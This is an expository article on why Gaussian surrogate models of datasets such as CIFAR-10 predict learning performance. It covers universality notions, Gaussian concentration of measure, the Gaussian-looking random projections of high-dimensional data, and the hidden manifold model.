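# Gaussian models of high-dimensional data: why they work and where they fail

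## What it means for a Gaussian model to stand in for a dataset

A Gaussian model replaces a real dataset, such as a set of photographs or sentences, with random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many dimensions) or from a distribution built out of Gaussians. A theorist then calculates how well a learning algorithm would do on these vectors. Real photographs are not Gaussian, but the calculated error rates are often close to those measured on real images. Over the past decade, researchers have written many papers trying to explain why the two agree and where the agreement stops.

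Theorists use Gaussian models out of necessity. A theory of learning has to start from some data distribution, the probability distribution that supposedly generated the examples in a dataset. A neural network is already a mathematical object and easy to write down, but the distribution of real data is not. Cui (2024), in the review *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, calls it a largely open question what the probability distribution of cat and dog pictures is, or of natural language. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, think a full analytical description of any real data distribution is impossible. They argue that theorists should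 instead look for a reduced description, with just enough detail to predict what a particular kind of learner will do. The favourite candidates are the mean and the covariance.

### From an image to a Gaussian

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. An image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a single point $x$ in a space of $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. With 256 brightness levels per number, there are roughly $10^{7398}$ possible images. The training set has 50,000, far too few to learn the distribution of images by counting how often each one occurs.

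We can estimate two summaries of the distribution. The mean, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[x]$, is the average image. The covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top]$, describes how each pair of coordinates varies together. For our image, it has about 4.7 million distinct entries, many of them large because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions.

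For photographs, the eigenvalues are very unequal because most coordinates largely repeat the others. *What Time Is It?* (2026), a paper on flow matching (a method for training image generators), reports that 217 of 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10's training images. A stricter count is the effective dimension, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, which equals $d$ when all the eigenvalues are equal and falls towards 1 when a single one dominates. Karkada and colleagues get a value of about 9 for unprocessed images from CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of the same kind.

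The Gaussian surrogate of a dataset is the Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, written $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$. A sample from it is $\mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers (3,072 of them for CIFAR-10 images). *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) builds two such "clones" of CIFAR-10. The first matches the mean but has identity covariance, so its coordinates are independent with variance 1. The second matches both the mean and the covariance. It therefore has the right average colours and the right correlations between pixels, but nothing in its construction produces features such as a cat's ears. Statisticians measure this missing structure with cumulants of third order and above, which are all zero for a Gaussian.

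The Gaussian surrogate makes analysis tractable. For any fixed weight vector $w$, the weighted sum $w^\top x$ is Gaussian under the surrogate, with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, and these two numbers completely determine its distribution.

A Gaussian mixture is more flexible than a single Gaussian. Each sample comes from one of several Gaussians, chosen at random. For CIFAR-10, the usual choice is one Gaussian per class, so each class, such as cats or ships, has its own mean and covariance. A mixture is generally not Gaussian. For example, if two classes have well-separated means, the data form two humps along the line joining those means, while a Gaussian has only one.

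The most permissive model starts from Gaussian noise and bends it. A Lipschitz map is a function $\Phi$ that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor $L$:

$$\|\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|.$$

An image generator is roughly a Lipschitz function that takes a vector of Gaussian noise and returns 3,072 pixel values. The distribution of its outputs is a Lipschitz image of a Gaussian. Every plain Gaussian belongs to this family, because the map $z \mapsto \mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z$ is Lipschitz, with constant $L$ equal to the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The family also includes many distributions that look nothing like a bell curve.

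### The learner and the size of the problem

Whether any of these models is good enough depends on what one asks of it, and most of the theory asks about generalized linear models. Such a model has one weight per coordinate and computes a score, $\theta^\top x$; the image affects the prediction only through that single number. To tell cats from ships, it might answer "cat" whenever the score is positive. Training picks the weights that minimize

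$$R(\theta)+\frac{\ell(y_1,\theta^\top x_1)+\dots+\ell(y_n,\theta^\top x_n)}{n},$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ training images and $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ is a loss that penalizes wrong scores, and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. A squared loss with a quadratic penalty gives ridge regression, and a logistic loss gives logistic regression.

Classical statistics holds the dimension $d$ fixed and lets the number of samples $n$ grow until the fitted weights settle and sampling noise no longer matters. Most work on Gaussian models instead uses the proportional regime, in which $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio (some papers write $p$ for $d$, and some only require the ratio to stay within fixed bounds). In this regime the sampling noise does not go away. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi,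 Louart and colleagues, 2026) shows, under its assumptions, that the variance of the fitted weights along any one direction is of order $1/n$. But there are on the order of $n$ directions, and their contributions to the score of a new image add up to an amount that does not vanish, so a theory in this regime has to account for the noise when predicting the error rate.

CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images per coordinate. Whether that counts as "proportional" is a matter of judgment, since the limit is defined for a sequence of growing datasets and a real dataset has one size. Theorists treat the limit as an approximation, and it can be adequate at quite small sizes. For example, one experiment by Yaakoubi and colleagues has 30 coordinates and 50 samples.

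### Gaussian data, Gaussian features, Gaussian-like performance

The statement that data "behave like Gaussians" can mean three things, and papers slide between them easily.

Saying that a Gaussian model stands in for a dataset can mean that the data themselves are nearly Gaussian. This is not literally true of images, because pixel values are bounded by black and white. A looser claim, which can be tested, is that histograms of the data along the leading principal directions look like bell curves. Karkada and colleagues checked the first four directions of several datasets. The histograms were fairly close to Gaussian for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN (photographed house numbers), even less so for MNIST (handwritten digits), and not at all for a table of mushroom attributes. Bell-shaped histograms along four directions are far from enough to make a 3,072-dimensional distribution Gaussian.

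It can also mean that features computed from the data are nearly Gaussian. The standard example is random features, which are the outputs of a neural-network layer with random, untrained weights. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) passed MNIST digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images through such layers, assigned the labels at random, and found that the training loss followed the Gaussian prediction. For CIFAR-10 they used the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, so no single feature can be Gaussian. The theorems require a milder condition. If $g$ is the Gaussian surrogate of the features $x$, then $u^\top x$ and $u^\top g$ should have nearly the same distribution for every direction $u$ in some large set, and the trained weights should point in a direction inside that set.

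Gaussian data can have non-Gaussian features. For example, a polynomial feature map may square a Gaussian coordinate, and the result is not Gaussian because it is never negative. Karkada and colleagues distinguish the assumption about data from the assumption about features because they use both to study kernel regression, which is linear regression in a large fixed space of nonlinear features, computed through a similarity function called the kernel. They treat the images as Gaussian to work out the covariance of the features, then treat the features as Gaussian to work out the error. They note that earlier work had already found the assumption about features reliable. They describe the assumption about raw images as stronger and more naive, and its success as more surprising.

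The remaining claim is only that the learner performs as it would if the data were Gaussian. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that, in high dimension, a Gaussian surrogate with matching first and second moments can replace certain non-Gaussian features without changing the learning curves (error against number of samples) at leading order. This is usually called Gaussian universality.

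Theorists usually prove that the test error on non-Gaussian features converges to the same value as on their Gaussian equivalent. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2022) gives conditions under which this holds. One set of conditions is that the loss is convex, the penalty is strongly convex, and the training and test errors of the Gaussian model converge. The last condition involves only the Gaussian model, and tools for checking it already exist. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) uses the equivalence to extend known exact formulas for the max-margin classifier, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, from Gaussian features to random features.

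The data need not be Gaussian for this match to hold. In *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, Mai and Liao (2024) describe a case where it holds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and say the classifier treats the pictures "as if they were Gaussian mixture data". The pattern also extends beyond linear classifiers. In *What Time Is It?*, a formula derived for Gaussian data closely matches the distribution of errors on real images when given only the images' covariance.

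### Performance, score and minimizer universality

Even the claim about the learner comes in inequivalent forms. Yaakoubi and colleagues separate three, and their vocabulary is worth adopting.

*Performance universality* holds if the test error, or another chosen measure of success, is asymptotically the same on the real data as on the Gaussian surrogate. For example, it holds for ridge regression when the coordinates have bimodal distributions and the label is a linear function of the input plus noise.

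*Score universality* means that the score $\hat\theta^\top x$ of a fresh input $x$, computed with the trained weights $\hat\theta$, follows a Gaussian distribution. We would expect this when the score is a sum of thousands of nearly independent contributions, none of which dominates.

*Minimizer universality* holds if the trained weight vector is Gaussian. If a thousand laboratories each collected 50,000 fresh images and fit the same model, any fixed weighted sum of the weights would then follow a bell curve across the laboratories. There is a good heuristic reason to expect this. The gradient is zero at the minimum, and rearranging that condition expresses the weights as roughly an average of many weakly dependent terms, one per training image, which is the kind of average that central limit theorems cover. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume this property without proving it, but they know of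 no empirical counterexample in the proportional regime.

One of these properties can hold without the others. In the ridge example, the test error matches even though the scores are visibly not Gaussian, because under squared loss the limiting error depends on the data only through the mean and covariance. If the loss includes a small absolute-error term, the surrogate no longer predicts the error. Scores can also be non-Gaussian when the weights are Gaussian. The score of a new image is the sum of its inner product with the average weight vector and a fluctuation that comes from the random training sample. The fluctuation is Gaussian, but the inner product has whatever distribution the images have along the average weight vector, and on MNIST this distribution can be far from Gaussian.

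Whether a Gaussian model predicts performance also depends on how performance is measured. Mai and Liao find cases where a classifier trained with squared loss is the same as for Gaussian data but its accuracy on new data differs. This doesn't contradict the ridge result, because average squared error depends on the mean and variance of the scores and their correlation with the labels, while the misclassification rate depends on how much of the score distribution falls on the wrong side of zero, and so on its shape. The papers also use different models for comparison. Mai and Liao compare the real data with a mixture, while Yaakoubi and colleagues compare them with a single Gaussian. Because of these differences, a dataset may pass one paper's test and fail the other's.

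### Four positions, and where they part

The most modest claim is that matching the data's mean and covariance is enough for a linear learner on fixed features. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) argues that Gaussian predictions succeed for ridge regression because it is sensitive only to second-order statistics. Karkada and colleagues make the bolder claim that raw photographs are "Gaussian enough" for kernel regression, and more so in complex datasets than in simple ones. A third approach, whose assumptions Yaakoubi and colleagues adopt, requires only that the data be a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, not that they be Gaussian themselves. The opposing position is that learning depends on structure a Gaussian lacks, such as the sparse, hierarchical and compositional structure that Simon and colleagues count among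 the regularities shared by natural datasets.

Cui uses universality classes to describe when a Gaussian model can stand in for a dataset. For a given learner, some set of statistics determines the outcome, and two datasets that share those statistics are interchangeable. Sometimes the mean and covariance are enough, but classifying extended manifolds (continuous families of points, such as all the views of one object) depends on finer geometry. Cui's assessment is that the field has no principled way to tell in advance which statistics matter.

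The case for a Gaussian model depends partly on where the labels come from. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) finds Gaussian behaviour in real images when the labels are unrelated to the structure of the data, but the labels people care about, such as cat or ship, do depend on that structure. The Lipschitz school models data as noise passed through a continuous map that stretches it by a limited amount, and such a map may be unable to produce sharply separate classes or very rare, very large values. It is also an empirical question whether real images concentrate, meaning that smooth functions of them are as nearly constant as this model implies. Most of the theorems assume fixed features, whereas a deep network changes its features as it learns, and with more data it may pick up statistics that were not detectable in a small sample. A separate question,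 which doesn't involve a learner, is how much of the distribution of photographs a single Gaussian reproduces.

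## Concentration of measure in high dimension

Concentration of measure means that a smooth function of many independent random numbers almost always takes nearly the same value. It matters for Gaussian models because the quantities a theorist wants to predict, such as a test error, depend on thousands of random numbers. If such a quantity hardly varies from one random dataset to the next, two data distributions that agree on its typical value give the same prediction. The sharpest version is for the standard Gaussian distribution and comes from a geometric problem about boundaries.

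### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

In the plane, a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. In the Gaussian version of the problem, the size of a set is the probability that a standard Gaussian vector lands in it, and the boundary is weighted by the Gaussian density. The shape with the smallest boundary is then a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane.

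Let $z$ be a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions, $A$ any set, and $A_r$ the set of all points within distance $r$ of $A$. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of a single standard Gaussian number. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

$$\text{if}\quad \mathbb{P}(z\in A)=F(a),\quad\text{then}\quad \mathbb{P}(z\in A_r)\ \ge\ F(a+r).$$

Half-spaces give equality, because enlarging one by $r$ moves the cut from $a$ to $a+r$. For very small $r$, the inequality implies that no set of the same probability has a smaller boundary than a half-space. For $r=3$, it implies that if a set contains half the probability, at most 0.13% of the distribution lies more than 3 units from it, since $F(3)\approx 0.9987$. This holds in every dimension, including 3,072, where two independent Gaussian vectors are typically about 78 units apart.

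*Isoperimetry and Gaussian Analysis* (Ledoux, 1994) recounts the proof, which starts from spheres. Paul Lévy and Erhard Schmidt independently proved that round caps have the smallest boundary among regions of a sphere with a given area. On a sphere of radius $\sqrt{N}$ in $N+1$ dimensions, any fixed number $d$ of the coordinates of a uniformly random point become standard Gaussian as $N$ grows, and a cap becomes a half-space. Christer Borell, and independently Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, used this limit in the 1970s to prove the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Vitali Milman made the case of large $r$ a subject of its own, using it on spheres to give a new proof that high-dimensional convex bodies have nearly round cross-sections.

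### From sets to functions

Let $f$ be an $L$-Lipschitz function with median $m$, and let $A$ be the set where $f\le m$, which has probability at least one half. At distance $r$ from $A$, $f$ is at most $m+Lr$, so $f$ can exceed $m+t$ only at points farther than $t/L$ from $A$. The isoperimetric inequality bounds the probability of such points by $1-F(t/L)$, which is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-t^2/2L^2}$. The same argument gives the same bound on the probability that $f$ falls below $m-t$.

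For the mean, which is usually easier to calculate, Ledoux describes a separate proof by Ibragimov, Sudakov and Tsirelson. Build $z$ gradually, by letting a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) run for one unit of time, and keep track of the expected final value of $f$ as the noise arrives. This expectation starts at $\mathbb{E}f(z)$ and ends at $f(z)$. Its sensitivity to new noise is never more than $L$, so it moves like a one-dimensional Brownian motion that runs for time $L^2$ at most. The chance that such a motion ever rises by $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2L^2}$. Counting both directions gives

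$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(z)-\mathbb{E}f(z)|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2}\Big).$$

The dimension does not appear in the bound.

A single coordinate of $z$ is a 1-Lipschitz function with standard deviation 1 in any dimension, so it is nearly constant only relative to the distances between points. A 1-Lipschitz function could differ by 78 between two vectors that are 78 apart, but the coordinate typically differs by about 1. The average of all 3,072 coordinates has a Lipschitz constant of only $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$, so it is nearly constant in absolute terms as well. A linear model's score with weights of length 1 behaves like the single coordinate. Concentration limits how often the score takes extreme values but leaves enough variation for a classifier to use.

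Tel Aviv University's *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (2005), a set of lecture notes, gives a simple argument for why the differences are so small. Take two independent Gaussian vectors $x$ and $y$, and move from $x$ to $y$ along the arc $x\cos\alpha+y\sin\alpha$. At each point on the arc, the position $u$ and the velocity $v$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and $f$ changes at the rate $\nabla f(u)\cdot v$. The velocity has length about 55, but its direction is independent of the gradient, and two independent directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular. The average size of $\nabla f(u)\cdot v$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,L$, or about $0.8L$. Over the whole quarter-circle, $f$ changes on average by no more than $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,L\approx1.25L$. For $f$ to change more, the gradient would have to line up with the path for most pairs of points, but many paths pass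 through the same region in different directions.

### The length of a Gaussian vector

The squared Euclidean norm $\|z\|^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For $d=3{,}072$, the norm is about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. The norm is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality, so the concentration inequality with $t=3$ implies that the probability that it differs from its mean by 3 or more is at most $2e^{-4.5}$, or about 2%.

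The true chance is far smaller. In high dimension the norm is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, so a deviation of 3 happens about twice in 100,000 draws. The general inequality is looser because it must hold for every 1-Lipschitz function, including a single coordinate, which varies more than the norm. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell of radius 55, even though the density is highest at the origin.

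Pixels do not have independent coordinates of equal variance. For a Gaussian vector $x$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, write the squared norm along the principal directions as $\|x\|^2=\lambda_1z_1^2+\dots+\lambda_dz_d^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. Its mean is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ and its variance is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. The variance relative to the squared mean is therefore

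$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}=\frac{2}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. With 3,072 equal variances, the squared norm has a standard deviation of 2.6% of its mean. With the effective dimension of about 9 that Karkada and colleagues measured on unprocessed photographs, the figure is 47%. A Gaussian surrogate of raw photographs does not live in a thin shell at all.

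The concentration inequality still holds for this surrogate, but it is much less useful. The norm of $\Sigma^{1/2}z$ is a Lipschitz function of $z$ with constant $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. With an effective dimension of 9, $\lambda_{\max}$ is between a ninth and a third of the total variance. The bound on the probability of a deviation falls to 2% only when the deviation reaches $3\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, which is at least as large as the norm's typical size.

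Some functions concentrate well despite strong correlations. The Tel Aviv notes consider Gaussian vectors whose coordinates each have variance at most 1 and may be correlated in any way. If all the coordinates are copies of one Gaussian number $z_1$, the norm is $\sqrt d\,|z_1|$, which varies widely. But the largest absolute coordinate is a 1-Lipschitz function of the underlying noise whatever the correlations, so the original bound still holds for it. Whether a quantity computed from images concentrates therefore depends on both the quantity and the covariance.

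### Lipschitz maps and the Poincaré inequality

Concentration survives any Lipschitz map. Let $x=\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, and let $f$ be a function of $x$ with Lipschitz constant $M$. Then

$$|f(\Phi(z))-f(\Phi(z'))|\ \le\ M\,\|\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')\|\ \le\ ML\,\|z-z'\|,$$

$$\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2M^2L^2}\Big).$$

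The argument does not require $x$ to look Gaussian, and it covers image generators that are Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise. However, the inequality weakens as $L$ grows. For example, the map that copies one Gaussian number into $d$ coordinates has $L=\sqrt d$, and the inequality gives almost no information about the norm of its output. The inequality is useful only when $L$ is small compared with the typical size of the data.

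One can also assume less than Gaussian-type concentration. A distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant $C$ if, for every smooth function $f$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)\ \le\ C\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

In words, a function can have large variance only if it is steep somewhere the data lie. The standard Gaussian satisfies the inequality with $C=1$ in every dimension, and its image under an $L$-Lipschitz map satisfies it with $C=L^2$. A distribution in two disconnected pieces does not satisfy it for any $C$, because a function equal to 0 on one piece and 1 on the other has positive variance but zero gradient wherever there are data.

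*Concentration of Measure* (2022), another set of lecture notes, presents the Poincaré inequality and the stronger log-Sobolev inequality as the functional-analytic counterpart of isoperimetry. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of an $L$-Lipschitz function by $CL^2$. For the norm of a standard Gaussian vector, combining this bound with Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability of a deviation of 3 or more from the mean is at most 1/9 (about 11%). The full concentration inequality lowers that bound to about 2%.

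One can get more out of the Poincaré inequality by applying it to $e^{sf/2}$ in place of $f$. The gradient then brings in a factor $s/2$, and

$$\Big(1-\frac{C L^2s^2}{4}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{sf}\ \le\ \big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{sf/2}\big)^2 .$$

This controls exponential averages only for $s<2/(L\sqrt C)$. The resulting tail bound has the form $e^{-ct/(L\sqrt C)}$, with $t$ in the exponent instead of $t^2$. Mikhail Gromov and Milman proved a bound of this kind for compact curved spaces, and Ledoux notes that it is weaker than the Gaussian one when the curvature is positive. A Poincaré inequality does not imply the Gaussian bound in general. The two-sided exponential distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality, but its tails are too heavy for it to be a Lipschitz image of a Gaussian.

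### Why most projections look Gaussian

Gaussians also appear in high-dimensional data that contain no Gaussian noise. Projecting a dataset onto a line means computing a weighted sum $\theta\cdot x$ for each data point $x$. For most choices of the direction $\theta$, the histogram of these sums looks like a bell curve. Sudakov published a version of this result in 1978. Diaconis and Freedman developed it in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984) to understand projection pursuit, a method in which a computer searches for revealing low-dimensional views of a dataset.

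Suppose the data have mean zero and an average variance of 1 per coordinate. Draw two independent data points $x$ and $x'$. Diaconis and Freedman showed that most projections approach a standard Gaussian as $d$ grows if

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}\to1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\to0 .$$

The points should all have about the same length, and most pairs should be nearly perpendicular. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) proved in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

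The proof in Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, in *A concentration theorem for projections*, shows where the bell curve comes from. Choose $\theta$ with independent standard Gaussian entries and project by $\theta\cdot x/\sqrt d$. For one fixed data point $x$, this number is exactly Gaussian over the choice of direction, with variance $\|x\|^2/d$. Averaging over the data points gives

$$\int \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\,\mu(d\sigma),$$

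where $\mu$ is the distribution of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ in the data. This is a mixture of Gaussians that share a centre and have different widths.

We still need to show that almost every individual direction gives nearly the same histogram as the average over directions. The fraction of data points that land in a given interval, after a little smoothing at the ends, is a Lipschitz function of $\theta$. Since $\theta$ is Gaussian, the concentration inequality applies to this fraction. The bell curve comes from the randomness of the direction, and the data themselves can be arbitrarily far from Gaussian.

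One example in the paper is a dataset of just $d+1$ points, the corners of a simplex (the high-dimensional version of a triangle). All corners are equally far from the centre, so the mixture has a single width. For $d=1{,}000$, Dasgupta and colleagues plot a random two-dimensional projection of the 1,001 corners next to 1,001 true Gaussian samples, and the two are hard to tell apart.

If the norms do not concentrate, the limit is not a single Gaussian. For example, suppose half the data points have squared norm $d/4$ and the other half $7d/4$. The average variance is still 1, but a typical projection has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a standard Gaussian, and its fourth moment is 4.7 instead of 3. The Gaussian surrogate matches the variance in every direction but not the shape in most of them. Dümbgen and Zerial give a more extreme example with sparse data, in which each coordinate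 is usually zero and occasionally very large. If the expected number of nonzero coordinates is 1, about 37% of the vectors are zero, so every projection has a spike of that size at zero.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the eigenvalues. For projections onto $k$ dimensions, the error bound of Dasgupta and colleagues is roughly $(\mathrm{ecc}\cdot k^2/d)^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The error is the largest difference in probability over all balls (intervals when $k=1$). The eccentricity, $\mathrm{ecc}$, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the variance of the narrowest Gaussians with non-negligible weight in the mixture. With 3,072 equal variances, equal norms and $k=1$, the bound is about 0.13. With an effective dimension of 9, it is at least about 0.58, which barely constrains a difference between two probabilities.

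The condition on pairs of points leads to the same conclusion. For any mean-zero data with covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(x\cdot x')^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, so the typical size of $x\cdot x'$ relative to $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$. That is 1.8% for 3,072 equal variances and about 33% for an effective dimension of 9. Two raw photographs are far from perpendicular, even after subtracting the average image, so the theorem gives little reason to expect bell curves from raw pixels. It does not rule them out, because every projection of exactly Gaussian data is Gaussian whatever the eigenvalues.

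In practice the effect can be stronger than the bounds suggest. Dasgupta and colleagues took images of the handwritten digit 1, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the spoken sound "s". Most random two-dimensional projections of each looked like mixtures of Gaussians with a common centre. They restricted each dataset to one category because a typical projection keeps two clusters separate if their centres are far enough apart, which spoils the result. For such data they recommend applying the theorem to each cluster on its own, which is an argument for using one Gaussian per class.

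The effect also fades as the projection keeps more dimensions. For projections from $d$ dimensions to $k$, Meckes (2013), in *Linear Projections of High-Dimensional Data*, bounds the average distance from a Gaussian by a quantity that shrinks like $d^{-2/(3k+4)}$, up to a logarithm. This rate is $d^{-2/7}$ for $k=1$ but slows to $d^{-1/17}$ for $k=10$. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding from a few normal-looking projections that the whole distribution is normal.

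### Typical directions and chosen directions

In all these theorems, "most directions" refers to directions picked uniformly at random. Unusual directions are very hard to find this way. In Meckes's theorem, the chance that a random projection's distance from Gaussian exceeds the average by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $Ce^{-cd\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ and $c$ are constants. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2009) uses a bound of this type to calculate a minimum waiting time for finding an unusual direction by random trials. With the exponential bound, this time grows exponentially with the dimension.

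A search that uses the data can find non-Gaussian projections much faster. When Dasgupta and colleagues projected the same three datasets onto their leading principal directions, they saw signs of non-Gaussian shapes that the random projections had not shown. Diaconis and Salzman (2008), in *Projection pursuit for discrete data*, conclude that the interesting projections are far from Gaussian. Duembgen (2024), in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, still treats the prevalence of Gaussian-looking projections as an obstacle to exploring data, and proposes an algorithm to search for the projection that differs most from a fitted Gaussian mixture.

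Even when the data are exactly Gaussian, a projection can differ from a standard Gaussian if its direction is chosen using the sample. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, study $n$ standard Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions, with $n/d$ approaching a fixed ratio $\alpha$. They compare distributions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. The largest distance between a one-dimensional projection of the sample and a standard Gaussian is $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The direction of greatest sample variance attains this maximum, and the points along it look like a Gaussian with standard deviation $1+1/\sqrt\alpha$ instead of 1. At CIFAR-10's ratio of about 16 images per coordinate, that standard deviation would be 1.25.

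With fewer samples than dimensions, a search over directions can find structure in pure noise. Montanari and Zhou cite a result of Bickel, Kur and Nadler which implies that, at $\alpha=1/2$, any distribution with second moment at most 1 appears along some direction. One such distribution has half the points at $-1$ and half at $+1$, so pure noise can show two perfect clusters. New samples projected onto the same direction would form a bell curve. This overfitting also occurs with a Gaussian surrogate, so it does not by itself make a Gaussian model fail.

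Non-Gaussian structure along a chosen direction is a concern when it also appears in new data. Suppose two classes are standard Gaussian clouds in 3,072 dimensions, with centres 6 units apart. Along a random direction, the centres are typically only about 0.1 apart and the histogram is indistinguishable from a single bell curve, but along the line joining the centres, the data form two separate humps. Training a linear classifier on enough examples will produce a direction close to that line, because that direction predicts the labels.

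## The case that means and covariances are enough for linear learners

A linear model's score is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates. If no coordinate dominates and the coordinates are only weakly dependent, the central limit theorem makes the score nearly Gaussian. On this view, the mean and covariance of the inputs determine how well the model performs. Sebastian Goldt, Florent Krzakala, Bruno Loureiro, Marc Mézard and Lenka Zdeborová developed the argument around 2020 with methods from statistical physics, and Hong Hu, Yue Lu, Andrea Montanari and Basil Saeed proved important parts of it. The argument is strongest for a linear readout, a linear model trained on fixed features, and it can fail once the features themselves have been trained for many steps.

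### The hidden manifold model

Real images occupy a low-dimensional region of pixel space. Estimates based on the distances between neighbouring images suggest that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, vary in about 14 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary in about 35. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) built a synthetic dataset with this property, the hidden manifold model, in *Modeling the Influence of Data Structure on Learning in Neural Networks*.

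To make one data point, draw a latent vector $z$ of $k$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Then take $d$ fixed directions $f_1,\dots,f_d$, each of length 1, and compute

$$x_j=\sigma(f_j\cdot z),\qquad j=1,\dots,d,$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. When $k$ is smaller than $d$, the points lie on a curved $k$-dimensional surface in $d$-dimensional space. The label is a function of $z$ and not of $x$, because what a picture shows depends on where it lies on the surface and not on any particular pixel. Random features fit the same description: $z$ is then the raw input, and the $f_j$ are the random weights of the layer.

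The vector $x$ is far from Gaussian, since its $d$ entries are all computed from the same $k$ numbers with no added noise. But suppose a linear model has fixed weights $\theta$ and the label depends on $z$ only through the number $t\cdot z$. The Gaussian equivalence property is that the score $\theta\cdot x$ and $t\cdot z$ are jointly Gaussian when $k$ and $d$ are large and of comparable size. It requires the weights to be "balanced", meaning roughly that they don't line up too closely with the directions $f_j$ that generated the data. These directions may be random, deterministic or learned, whereas earlier results from random matrix theory required them to be random.

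### A nonlinear feature as signal plus noise

Since $f_j$ has length 1, the number $u=f_j\cdot z$ is a standard Gaussian. Any feature $\sigma(u)$ can be split into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

$$\sigma(u)=a+b\,u+r(u),\qquad a=\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(u),\quad b=\mathbb{E}\,u\,\sigma(u).$$

With these choices of $a$ and $b$, the remainder $r(u)$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $u$. Its variance is $c^2=\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(u)^2-a^2-b^2$. The Gaussian surrogate replaces $r(u)$ with $c\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh standard Gaussian variable for each feature.

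For ReLU, $\sigma(u)=\max(u,0)$, and the coefficients are

$$a=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399,\qquad b=\frac12,\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}-\frac14}\approx0.301,$$

so the replacement is

$$\max(u,0)\ \longrightarrow\ 0.399+0.5\,u+0.301\,\varepsilon .$$

About 73% of the feature's variance is linear in $u$, and the other 27% becomes noise.

This describes a single feature poorly. A ReLU feature is zero half the time and never negative, while its replacement is negative about a quarter of the time. The remainder equals $|u|/2-0.399$, so $u$ determines it completely. We can treat it as independent noise only because a readout adds up many features. Two random directions in $k$ dimensions have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt k$, but the remainders of the two corresponding features have a correlation of only about $1/k$ because they contain no linear part.

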